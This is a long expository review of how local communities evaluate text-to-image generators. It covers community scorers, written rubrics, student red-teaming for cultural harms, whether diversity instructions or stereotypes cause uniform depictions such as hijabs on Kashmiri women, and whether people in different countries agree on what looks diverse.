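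### Filtering out bad pictures

A developer could use a Community Scorer to screen pictures before users see them. The researchers simulated this by keeping only pictures that scored at least 4. They counted a picture as good if the lead had rated it 4 or 5 and bad if the lead had rated it 1 or 2.

The untrained scorer was almost useless as a filter, since it kept 95–100% of the bad pictures. The Community Scorers kept only 20–50% of the bad pictures, but they also discarded 10–31% of the good ones. If a generator produced equal numbers of good and bad pictures, the share of bad ones among those that reached users would fall from 50% to about 18% at the better end of both ranges, or 42% at the worse end.

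The filter might not make a set of pictures more diverse. The researchers say their method doesn't address diversity, and φ scores each picture separately, so it can't measure how similar the pictures in a set are. If the scorer learned that the lead liked pictures of smiling blind students with braille devices, filtering might make a set more uniform, though the researchers didn't test this.

The library could help because its themes and labels provide categories that the community chose, such as degree of sight loss or type of work. A developer could measure the entropy of a batch of pictures across these categories, then use the scorer to check the quality of each picture, but someone would still have to decide what mix to aim for.

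Scaling up would depend more on people than on computers. Training each scorer took less than three and a half hours on one processor, whereas each lead worked about 39 days (three days a week for 13 weeks). At that rate, 100 communities would need about 3,900 days, or roughly 17 years of full-time work, not counting the time of the members the leads consulted. A large AI company could probably pay for this. Finding 100 organisations that their members trust may be harder, and some communities have no organisation. New generators also make new kinds of mistake, so the ratings might need regular updates.

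The researchers found that even a few ratings improved a scorer, and that the gains levelled off at around 300. But one community supplied fewer than that, and its scorer was unreliable.

### Rules that people can read

A Community Scorer returns a number without a reason, so community members can't easily check what it has learned. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried written rules instead. They held one-hour workshops with 10 blind and low-vision people in Britain, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Each group discussed two objects from its own culture, and the researchers turned its views into a short list of yes-or-no criteria.

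The criteria for pictures of a blind person's guide cane require the cane to be about five feet long, with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It can't be a wooden walking stick or have stripes like a candy cane. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. The researchers left out features that participants disagreed about, such as red tape on the cane.

When the team had GPT-4o write its own lists, some were quite good, but the one for a braille notetaker required a display "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. This supports the argument that insiders have knowledge that a general model lacks.

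The written lists exposed many faults in the generated pictures. Five generators made 50 pictures of each object. Of the guide cane pictures, 40% passed, but none of the pictures of the *Chundan Vallam*, Kerala's racing snake boat, did.

Applying the lists automatically was less successful. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with the researchers on 78–88% of pictures, depending on the object. But most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with them at least as often for five of the six objects. GPT-4o also passed 17% of the snake boat pictures. It had particular trouble with shapes and arrangements, such as whether the dots in a picture formed valid braille.

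Written rules take fewer resources to create than a library and are easier to dispute, but they suit objects better than scenes. They can also be too strict. A rule about braille devices would exclude a respectful picture of a blind student in an inclusive classroom if the device looked slightly wrong, although the Kenyan lead would still rate the picture highly.

Johnson and colleagues don't expect their lists to work everywhere. They note that people in Tanzania, for example, might want different rules for a guide cane.

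### Harms that a general list leaves out

Communities can also show what they want by pointing out what is wrong. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students for red teaming, which means trying to make a model fail. The students came from four universities, in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Cape Coast in Ghana, and Kano in Nigeria. The team avoided capitals and the largest Indian cities because people elsewhere have even less influence on AI safety.

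More than 500 students attended workshops on AI safety, then wrote prompts based on local life, in any language they liked. Each prompt produced 12 pictures from several models, and the students flagged the harmful ones. Teaching staff checked their submissions. Over 12 weeks at each university, the students flagged 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures.

The form listed familiar kinds of harm, including violence, sexual content, hate, and stereotypes. Students could also choose "other" and explain the problem in their own words. In Ghana and India, these explanations revealed several harms that were missing from the list:

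- Some pictures broke religious norms, such as one of people wearing sandals in a temple.
- Others ignored local customs. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands, but had expected the child to touch the elder's feet.
- Some showed bad omens, such as a monitor lizard inside a house.

A filter for violent or sexual pictures would not stop any of these. The students also found images that left out the requested group entirely. A prompt for a surgeon from the Ewe, an ethnic group in Ghana, produced a white man operating on a sheep.

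Other complaints were about sameness. The prompt "a religious Indian" produced only images of Hindus, and a prompt for a bride at an Indian wedding produced only North Indian ceremonies. A skin-tone target wouldn't have caught either problem.

The number of flagged pictures doesn't measure how often generators fail, because the students were looking for failures. They were also younger, better educated and probably more familiar with Western media than most people around them. The models included Imagen 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The Nigerian students left too few comments for Rastogi and colleagues to include them in the analysis of new harms.

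The team compared its results with an earlier online contest in which more than half of the participants were probably from North America. In the contest, 74% of prompts mentioned something specific to a culture, compared with 58% of the students' prompts. But the students' prompts covered a wider range of topics, with more about food, rituals and local law. Local participation seems to have widened the range of topics rather than increased the share of prompts that refer to culture.

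The work also had a human cost. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

### Whose standard applies?

Even with a scorer for every community, a developer would still need to know which one to use. In the Community Scorer tests, the researchers already knew this and gave the model the community's name, a description of it and the type of disability. The prompts usually named the disability too, or gave a clear clue such as a guide dog.

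The researchers used the same 40 test prompts for the Kenyan short-stature group and the American dwarfism group. One prompt, "A person with dwarfism attending a wedding", doesn't mention a country, so either group's scorer could apply.

The user's location is an unreliable guide when the pictures will be used elsewhere, and the prompt may not name a place. The system could look for clues in the wording, since the Kenyan lead preferred "people of short stature" and the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism", but most users won't know about that difference. Asking the user would be more reliable, although it would slow down every such request.

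It isn't clear how much the choice would matter here. The researchers don't report whether the Kenyan scorer could predict the American lead's ratings, or the reverse. That would directly test whether one community's standard transfers to another.

If the standards do differ, it is probably better to use each scorer for half of the pictures, so that both standards appear in the set, than to apply both scorers to every picture. Suppose a picture scores 5 with the Kenyan scorer and 2 with the American one. The average is 3.5, so the picture would fail a threshold of 4 even though one group would love it. A threshold of 3 would accept it, although the other group would consider it bad. Requiring both groups' approval would leave only pictures that neither minds, which might remove much of the local detail.

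People can also belong to several communities. A blind Kenyan woman of short stature could reasonably appeal to two of the three libraries, and perhaps to a third standard for her tribe.

Prompts such as "a doctor" are harder still, because they don't name any community. A scorer could judge whether a picture of a blind doctor was respectful, but not how many doctors in a set should be blind. Communities can't each set their own share, because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. Someone has to divide the pictures among them, perhaps with the minimum shares that a worldwide standard might use. Locally defined pluralism therefore works better for deciding how a group is shown than for deciding how often it appears.

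A community may also object to what the user has asked for. Students in Ghana flagged a prompt for Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo. A student in India flagged one for a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a generator should respond to such requests. Refusing them would give communities a veto over other people's pictures, and a museum might need the picture of the fishermen to explain the taboo.

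A reasonable compromise would let communities decide the details a prompt leaves open and let users decide the rest. In a scene set in Ghana, where people frown on waving with the left hand, a man would wave with his right unless the user asked otherwise. But the generator would need to know where the scene was set, and the prompt behind that complaint, "An African man waving", didn't specify a country.

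## Whether diversity targets or stereotypes cause the failure

The participant from Kashmir, IN-15, blamed the hijabs in the images she generated on a Western idea of diversity. But her prompt specified a Kashmiri woman, so the generator may have drawn a stereotype of one. Qadri and colleagues adopted her explanation without testing it, and their paper doesn't name the model or describe any instructions it was given.

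The wording of the prompt is a reason to suspect that a stereotype caused the failure. The diversity instructions that OpenAI has described apply to people whom the user leaves unspecified, and "a Kashmiri woman" already specifies gender and origin. If such an instruction had applied, the images should also have varied in some way, such as in age or dress. A target built in by fine-tuning is harder to rule out, because it could affect every prompt.

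The two causes can also combine. If prompt revision changed "a woman" to "a Muslim woman", the word "Muslim" would have come from the diversity target and the hijab from the image model's stereotype.

### Why the cause matters

If a diversity target causes the sameness, the developer needs a different one, perhaps based on the Valley's population. A new target may do little if the cause is a stereotype, in which case the developer needs better training data or better prompt revision.

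Suppose a generator draws hijabs on 92% of Kashmiri women without a diversity instruction and 95% with one. Deleting the instruction would change about three pictures in a hundred. If the figures were 40% and 95%, deleting it would solve most of the problem. A user who saw only the finished pictures couldn't tell these cases apart, since 95% of the women would wear hijabs in both.

### The same clothes for every occasion

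People had made complaints like IN-15's before the workshop she attended. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. The participants suggested subjects, and the researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each one through two of four image models. Participants then discussed four pictures per prompt.

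They described three kinds of failure. Sometimes the models didn't recognise a subject, such as the folk tale of Heer Ranjha, for which they drew a lone man dressed like a king instead of the lovers. Sometimes a dominant culture stood in for others, as when "South Asian family" produced clothes that looked Indian to Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. And sometimes the pictures repeated a cliché, such as a dusty street for the city of Peshawar.

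The hijabs are one of the stereotypes. Pakistani participants said that Muslim women in the pictures constantly wore veils or headscarves. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although Western clothes are common among Pakistani men. Participants accepted headscarves in pictures of a religious festival such as Eid but objected to seeing them everywhere.

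Pictures of Indian houses of worship had a different problem: they mostly left out religions other than Hinduism, although about 14% of Indians are Muslim. If the models had been adding Muslims for diversity, they would probably have done so here. Instead, they seem to associate each place name with a stock image. This is only weak evidence against the diversity explanation, because the prompts were about buildings and the models may not have had any target for religion. The researchers also didn't vary the wording of prompts systematically, which they said limited what they could infer about causes.

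Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, tested whether image generators keep showing people in national costume when the activity changes. They define "exoticism" as exaggerating some features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. Their prompts described a person from one of 16 countries doing something ordinary, such as cooking, hiking or buying groceries. They used Stable Diffusion XL for the main test and DALL·E 3 for comparison.

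For each country, they compared pictures of a person doing an activity with pictures of a person from that country doing nothing in particular. Software turned each picture into a list of numbers, a and b, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in each list, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. Nearly identical pictures score close to 1. A low score means the activity changed the picture a lot, for instance by putting the person in an apron or hiking boots.

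The average score was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. India scored 0.70. Colombia, the lowest of the 13, still scored 0.63. Papua New Guinea scored 0.88, and its images showed shirtless people in face paint whatever they were doing. Images of Mexicans showed them wearing sombreros while playing football and cooking.

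The measure covers the whole picture, so landscape, skin tone and camera angle, as well as clothing, can raise the score. The number of pictures is also uncertain, because the main text gives 25 per prompt and the appendix gives two. But the gap between the two groups of countries is large, and the researchers' own inspection of the pictures supports their interpretation.

Ghosh and colleagues' pictures of Indian Muslims come closest to the Kashmiri case. A Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap in the operating theatre, while a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap. A Muslim bowler in the national cricket team also wore a skullcap, though Muslim players have long represented India without one. A prompt describing a Muslim going to school produced a picture of a girl in a headscarf. These are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often each type of headgear appeared.

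Stable Diffusion XL has no prompt revision step, so a hidden diversity instruction can't explain why the people in its images kept the same clothes, but its training data probably can. The paper also includes a few pictures from Kalaido.ai, an Indian generator, in which men and women do the same activities without the stock costumes. That suggests local data might help, but the two systems differ in other ways too.

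A user may not be able to remove stereotyped clothing by asking for something else. When Ghosh's team requested people in caps, the images showed Americans in baseball caps but Indigenous Americans still in feathered headgear. Dai and colleagues found something similar with Qwen-Image. In scenes where the model's default was strongest, 31% of the images showed the stereotype even though the request went against it. A request for a Kashmiri woman without a hijab could fail in the same way.

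Researchers can also measure the link between a place and head coverings directly. Google researchers did this in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023), using 2,940 pictures of "face of a person from X", with a country in place of X. Software labelled the head coverings, and the researchers compared Arab countries with the rest using normalised pointwise mutual information:

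nPMI = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of pictures whose prompt named an Arab country, p(y) is the share with a head covering, and p(x, y) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. If the shares were 20%, 25% and 15%, the score would be about 0.58.

A high score doesn't prove that the pictures are wrong, because head coverings are more common in some countries than in others. It also doesn't show the cause. The researchers suggested looking for the stereotype in the training data, but a later step could have added it.

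### What prompt revision adds

In commercial systems, one such later step is prompt revision, which Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined separately from the image model in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room" or "a lawyer", covering 14 areas of life. They then translated each prompt and added a place, using 31 pairings of a place with one of 15 languages. With the English originals, these form WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts.

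They gave the prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and collected the revised text and the pictures. DALL·E 3 refused prompts unevenly, including 72% of the political prompts about China, so its results have gaps.

The first measure, the Contextual Markedness Score, shows how far naming a place moves the revised text away from the system's default. Software converts the revised prompt without a place into a list of numbers e₀, and the revised prompt with the place into a list e₁. Then

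markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

The score is 0 if adding a place, such as "in Italy", does not change the meaning of the revised text. A living room in Italy may well look different from one in Finland, so the score should rarely be 0, and the useful comparison is between places. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland reached 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high.

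Language could explain part of this, because the default prompts and those for the United States and Britain were all in English. But it can't explain all of it, because the prompts for Australia and India were also in English, and both countries were further from the default than Germany, whose prompts were in German.

The second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score, shows whether a system adds the same few words whatever the subject. Urman and colleagues listed the words that revision had added for each place and looked for distinctive ones, meaning words that were common for that place and rare for others. They calculated two shares:

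- Prevalence, P, is the share of the different words added for a place that count as distinctive.
- Spread, S, is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

The flattening score is their average:

flattening = (P + S) / 2

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Only 15–22% of the words added for them were distinctive (prevalence), but the top ten appeared in 77–96% of the prompts (spread). For example, a place with a prevalence of 18% and a spread of 90% would score 0.54.

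The ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman's team says that flattening requires both shares to be high, but in a simple average a high spread can make up for a low prevalence. A place with shares of 40% and 60% would score 0.50, below the Swiss example. A geometric mean, √(P × S), would reverse the order, with 0.49 for that place and 0.40 for the Swiss example.

The added words are clearer evidence. For Finland, the systems added snow, pine and birch, even to prompts about advertising or politics. They added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, deserts and thobes (long robes) for Saudi Arabia, and sombreros, mariachi bands and cactuses for Mexico. DALL·E 3's revised prompt for an Australian opposition politician included the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

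Depending on the system, 33–46% of the terms that distinguished a place's pictures also distinguished its revised prompts. The rest may have come from the image model. Even the overlap doesn't prove that the prompts caused what appeared in the pictures, since an image model might have drawn snow, for example, without being told to.

### Testing the same image model with and without revision

To find out what revision causes, Urman and colleagues gave the original and revised prompts for four English-speaking contexts to two image models without a revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. The revised prompts came from GPT Image's system, with GPT-5.4-nano as the language model. The researchers kept all settings the same within each pair, had another AI model describe the pictures, and calculated the two scores from the descriptions.

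Each cell below gives the score for the original prompts, then for the revised ones. The markedness scores are medians.

| Place | Markedness, SDXL | Markedness, FLUX.2 | Flattening, SDXL | Flattening, FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.58, 0.66 | 0.70, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.98 |
| India | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.69, 0.74 | 0.99, 1.02 | 1.01, 1.03 |
| Britain | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.59, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.96 | 0.85, 1.29 |
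| United States | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.63 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.64 |

Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so the researchers seem to have added the shares here instead of averaging them. The scores for original and revised prompts can still be compared with each other, but not with the earlier scores. Markedness rose significantly in every case except India in SDXL (p = 0.09).

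This is strong evidence that revision can cause stereotyping, because only the wording changed within each pair. In FLUX.2's pictures of Britain, the share of descriptions with the word "jack", as in Union Jack, rose from 12% to 40%. Deserts appeared in none of its Australian pictures before revision and in 14% afterwards.

India was a partial exception because the image models already produced bindis (forehead marks), dhotis (men's wrapped garments) and curry from the original prompts. Revision added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (floor patterns). India scored higher on flattening before revision than Australia or the United States did after it. India is the closest of the four countries to IN-15's case, so these results suggest that a generator might keep drawing hijabs on Kashmiri women even if its developer switched off prompt revision.

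The experiment covered only four English-language contexts and one revision system. The researchers later added Switzerland, where they separated the effect of revising a prompt from the effect of translating it. Revision still added items such as lederhosen and fondue. They haven't run the comparison for Finland, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or Mexico, so the evidence that revision causes the clichés in the pictures is indirect for those places.

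Most of the words that became more common described scenery or objects, such as rain, buses and eucalyptus trees. One of the few words about clothing was "kurta", a loose shirt, which rose from 8% to 17% of FLUX.2's Indian pictures. The study therefore provides more evidence about how revision changes the setting of a picture than about how it changes the people shown.

### Traces of a diversity instruction

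DALL·E 3's revised prompts show signs of an attempt at diversity. When Urman's team asked for "a family" without naming a place, one revised prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. The default may therefore already reflect a diversity instruction. If the system drops the diversity wording when a prompt names a place, the markedness score will rise even if the system adds no stereotype.

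More surprisingly, the ten most distinctive words DALL·E 3 added for China included Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan, all names of ethnic groups in China. None of them made the top ten for Imagen or GPT Image. A likely explanation is that DALL·E 3 was following a diversity instruction by naming Chinese groups rather than American ones. That would be almost the opposite of what IN-15 described.

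It wouldn't rule out her explanation, though. The names were in the prompts, and the groups may not have been recognisable in the pictures. An instruction that varied the groups of a whole country could also add more Muslims to pictures of the Valley.

Two other studies did isolate a diversity instruction. Wan and colleagues added one to prompts about historical events, and the pictures then included more racial groups. Park and colleagues ran the same image models with their usual system prompts, with none, and with FairPro's instructions to vary whatever the user had left open. For prompts that named only an occupation, they measured how alike the pictures were, with lower scores meaning more variety:

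| Model | Usual system prompt | No system prompt | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.895 | 0.882 | 0.856 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.744 |

The instructions increased variety in both models, which counts against the idea that diversity instructions generally make pictures more alike. But Park's team tested occupations without naming places, and used software to judge the pictures. Their results can't show whether the same instructions would add variety to pictures of Kashmir.

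They also found that prompts specifying a sex, age, ethnicity or appearance produced more skew in the unspecified features than prompts naming only an occupation. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Similarly, a stereotype could lead a model to show "a Kashmiri woman" only in a hijab, even without a diversity target.

On this evidence, a stereotype is the more likely cause of IN-15's pictures. Ghosh's team found Stable Diffusion XL repeating national costumes without any hidden instruction, and Urman's team found Indian clichés in pictures from unrevised prompts. But neither study tested Kashmir or compared pictures made with and without a demographic diversity instruction. They show that stereotyping by place is common and that prompt revision can add to it, but not whether diversity targets do too.

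### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would use one image model and one language model, and would make pictures from each prompt in three ways:

1. The image model receives the user's prompt unchanged.
2. The language model first rewrites the prompt, with instructions only to add detail.
3. The language model rewrites it with the same instructions plus one sentence asking for a diverse range of people where the user hasn't specified them.

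The difference between the first two versions shows what ordinary rewriting does, and the difference between the last two shows what the diversity sentence does. Here is how the share of Kashmiri women in hijabs might look under each explanation, using invented figures:

| Cause of the hijabs | Prompt unchanged | Rewritten for detail | Diversity sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype in the image model | 95% | 95% | 95% |
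| Stereotype added by rewriting | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Diversity instruction | 50% | 50% | 95% |

Real results would probably be mixed. A result like the first row would show that the diversity sentence neither causes the sameness nor fixes it. If the share fell in the last column, the sentence would be helping.

The prompts should include "a Kashmiri woman", "a woman in Srinagar" (the Valley's largest city) and "a woman", because a diversity instruction may affect only the prompts that leave identity open. The places should include two where the same group is a majority in one and a minority in the other, such as the Valley and Jammu, with somewhere like Texas for comparison. If the instruction added variety in Texas and Jammu but not in the Valley, that would be direct evidence that the target doesn't transfer.

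People who live in each place should judge sets of pictures without knowing which version produced them. They should say how varied the people in each set seem and in what ways, including details such as headscarf styles. Researchers could count the hijabs separately.

The experiment would need only about 140 pictures per version of a prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 95% at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the pictures are independent. Finding enough local judges would probably be harder than making the pictures.

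Anyone could run this test on freely downloadable models. Commercial products are harder to test because users usually can't switch off prompt revision or see its instructions. Urman and colleagues could study only systems that returned the revised text, and they had to leave out xAI's generator after it began returning a blank in early 2026. The companies could delete the diversity sentence from their own systems' instructions and run the test. If a company had built in its target by fine-tuning, it would need to compare the finished model with a version trained without that step, which outsiders rarely have.

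## Whether people in different places agree on what looks diverse

An experiment with judges in the Kashmir Valley, Jammu and Texas would be easiest to interpret if they all meant the same thing by "varied". Developers could then measure diversity the same way everywhere and change only the target for each place. But if judges in different places would score the same four pictures differently, developers need a local measure as well as a local target.

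People can disagree about pictures in at least three ways:

- They can disagree about what is in the picture. One viewer sees Swiss national dress where another sees Bavarian.
- They can disagree about which differences are noticeable. One viewer is struck by the women's skin tones and another by their clothes.
- They can disagree about which differences a generator ought to show. Two viewers both notice that every house in a set is a hut, but only one of them minds.

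Viewers need to agree only on the first two points to share a measure. If they disagree on the third, they could still use the same measure with different targets.

### Eight annotators in four countries

The most direct evidence comes from a study of photographs. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) wanted to make image search results more diverse without relying on a fixed list of features such as skin tone. They hired eight annotators, two each in Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines. The annotators looked at three photographs side by side and chose the one whose subject differed most from the other two. One annotator from each country judged each of the 30,000 triplets.

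The researchers had tried two other formats and preferred this one partly because annotators agreed more often. In a trial of 30 comparisons, agreement was 84% in one group of four annotators and 91% in the other, compared with 83% and 85% for the runner-up. They thought 18 of the 30 had a clear right answer, so these figures partly reflect easy questions.

The team then built a diversity measure in two steps:

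1. They started with CoCa, a model that turns a picture or a phrase into 1,408 numbers. They gave it phrases that combined an adjective with a kind of person, such as "Buddhist doctor", and found the 12 directions in which the numbers varied most. They kept those directions and removed information about backgrounds.
2. They adjusted the resulting 12 numbers to fit the annotators' choices. If all four annotators picked photograph 1, for example, photographs 2 and 3 should be more similar to each other than either is to photograph 1.

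The similarity of photographs A and B is

s(A, B) = 1 − |e(A) − e(B)|

where e(A) is the adjusted list of numbers for A, and the vertical bars give the distance between the two lists. If the votes imply that A is more like B than like C, the penalty during training is

max(0, s(A, C) − s(A, B))

The penalty is zero when the measure already puts the two pairs in the right order.

The adjectives came from Google's chatbot Bard, which built on suggestions from a focus group of 18 experts, most of them in the United States. The annotators' choices could change the weight of each of the 12 directions but couldn't add a new one.

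To test the measure, the researchers used it to choose nine photographs from 100 search results. Annotators said whether this set or the nine most relevant results were more diverse. For searches about occupations, the share that became more diverse was 57 percentage points higher than the share that became less diverse. Choosing by skin tone and gender alone gave a difference of 31 points. On a second collection, with more kinds of variety to choose from, the differences were 54 and 42 points, respectively.

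Skin tone and gender therefore miss much of what these annotators considered diverse. The test is weaker evidence that the measure would suit other people, because the judges came from the same pool of eight people whose choices trained it. The measure also got at least one comparison wrong in 66% of the triplets held back for testing.

### Why everyone picked the woman in the hijab

Twelve triplets showed one person in a hijab and two in Western clothes. Annotators in all four countries consistently picked the person in the hijab as the most different. In two further triplets, one woman differed from the other two by wearing a hijab, and another differed by skin tone. The woman in the hijab got three of the four votes in one triplet and all four in the other.

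The hijab isn't the usual dress in any of the four countries. Muslims are a minority in all of them, though a large one in India and Ghana. The Kashmir Valley in India is an exception, but Srinivasan and colleagues don't report where in India their annotators lived or what religion they followed. Only one Indian annotator judged each triplet, so the result can't show how people in the Valley would have answered.

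The mix of people in the triplets also favoured this answer. When two of three people wear Western clothes, the one in a hijab may stand out in Srinagar as much as in São Paulo. If a triplet had shown two women in hijabs and one without, annotators might well have picked the one without.

That possibility is encouraging for a shared measure. If a set already contains eight similar women in hijabs, a measure based on distance should score adding a bareheaded woman higher than adding another woman in a hijab, which is close to what the participant from Kashmir asked for. A rule based on normic diversity with an American norm would score a ninth woman in a hijab as high as the first.

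A shared measure is more likely to fail on finer differences. People in the Valley may immediately notice that three women have tied their headscarves differently, while annotators elsewhere may notice only that all three are wearing headscarves. A triplet of women in different styles of headscarf would test this, but none of the 12 triplets did.

### The same features with different weights

Viewers can notice the same features and still disagree about how diverse a set looks. Suppose a viewer's score for a set is

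D = w₁ × (share of pairs that differ in skin tone) + w₂ × (share of pairs that differ in dress)

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much each difference matters to the viewer. Each set has four women, who form six pairs. In the first set, all four women wear hijabs, but two have light skin and two have dark skin, so four pairs differ in skin tone and none differ in dress. In the second set, all four have the same skin tone but only two wear hijabs, so four pairs differ in dress and none differ in skin tone.

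| Viewer's weights | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone 0.7, dress 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Skin tone 0.3, dress 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The eight annotators gave some features more weight than others. In another 100 triplets, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender expression. In 81 of these, the annotators chose the person who differed in gender expression.

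Studies conflict on whether people in different countries weight facial features differently when they compare faces. For *A View From Somewhere* (2023), Andrews, Joniak and Xiang collected 638,180 judgements from 1,645 people about which of three faces was least like the others. They trained a model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each facial feature. A classifier using these weights could tell American annotators from Indian ones fairly well, scoring about 86–88% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

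Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten collections of judgements, including that one. For faces, people relied on the same features and differed mainly in the weights they gave them. But Higashi's model summarised each person's judgements in four numbers, and these hardly predicted the person's race or region of ancestry. The earlier team kept a separate weight for every feature, which may explain the conflicting results.

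Both results are compatible with a shared list of features whose weights can be adjusted. Adjusting the weights might not take much data, because Higashi's model could estimate a person's pattern of judgement from 10 to 20 answers. But this improved predictions only slightly, raising the correlation between predicted and actual attractiveness ratings from 0.59 to 0.62.

Neither study answers the question about hijabs. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang told annotators to ignore accessories, and people may judge clothing differently from faces. In one group of Higashi's art raters, the main difference was largely a taste for abstract or figurative work, and 28% leaned the opposite way from the majority. Such reversals were far less common among students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks. Higashi couldn't tell whether culture, age or recruitment explained the gap.

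### Judging pictures of one's own country

People from the same country don't always agree about pictures of it. For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) worked with 59 people from 19 countries. They first held online workshops with 34 people to plan a checklist for judging cultural sensitivity, but dropped the checklist after participants warned against a universal test.

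The researchers formed small groups from Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Each group had one member of the research team and two or three other people from the same culture. Google's Gemini made 39 pictures for each country, three for each of 13 prompts on subjects such as breakfasts and birthdays. The evaluators wrote down what they expected to see, then rated how well each picture answered the prompt, how well it reflected reality and how coherent it was. They also said whether it was stereotyped or demeaning and how it made them feel, then discussed the pictures as a group.

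The groups agreed on some points. Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. Evaluators in five groups repeatedly complained that the clothes were too heavily patterned or didn't match what people wear now. The Kazakh and South Korean groups found neighbouring cultures mixed into pictures of their own.

The researchers measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha:

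α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that. Averaged over the different ratings, it was 0.53 in the Pakistani group and 0.42 in the Irish group, both made up of women of similar age, but only 0.01 in the South Korean group and −0.06 in the Nigerian group. The groups were so small that one person's opinions can change these figures a lot.

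When asked for an image of a person in Switzerland, Gemini showed someone in Bavarian lederhosen. In the Swiss group, two French-speaking evaluators rated its coherence 5 and 4 out of 5, but the only German-speaking evaluator rated it 1. A measure based on the French speakers' ratings would count the costume as Swiss.

The South Korean case is harder to classify. Only the youngest evaluator called several pictures demeaning. She thought they promoted double eyelids as a standard of beauty. The two older evaluators, both 57, may not have noticed the eyelids, or may have noticed and not minded. A yes-or-no rating can't distinguish between these explanations, though a discussion could.

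The Swiss and Ugandan groups differed over what a generator should show. The Swiss evaluators found every picture stereotyped but none demeaning, and said Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists. The Ugandans called 60% of their pictures demeaning, and one feared the pictures would deter tourists. The pictures of Uganda showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

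### Several settings for one prompt

Workshop participants also discussed what a generator should do when a prompt names no culture. A request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Some participants accepted that a generator needs a default, but not that it should always be Western. They suggested returning pictures from several cultural settings, so that users could choose one that fits. One participant wanted a wider range of settings for doctors, whom generators tend to associate with Western medicine.

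This would spare a developer from deciding which breakfast is standard, and it would work even if viewers never agreed. But a screen has room for only a few settings, so someone would still have to choose them. The proposal also wouldn't add variety within a setting. The Kashmiri option, for example, could always show the same kind of woman in a hijab.

### Stated and unstated expectations

A larger study, *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), asked people in ten countries whether pictures met their expectations. It recruited at least 25 raters each from Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four image models made 3,637 pictures from 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture.

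The raters separated what the prompt stated from what it only implied. For example, a Hindu couple exchanging vows is a stated expectation, while the sacred fire and the priest are unstated ones. Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Stated expectations played a part in 68% of those cases (about 30% of all ratings) and unstated ones in 49% (about 22% of all ratings), with some overlap.

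The complaints varied by country. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of comments concerned something the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, most concerned something unstated, such as a missing ritual or the wrong clothes. Canadian raters also complained of too little demographic diversity and too few Indigenous people. The summaries for other regions didn't include that complaint, which suggests that a varied mix of people may itself be a local expectation. The evidence is weak, though, because a language model wrote the summaries from groups of comments.

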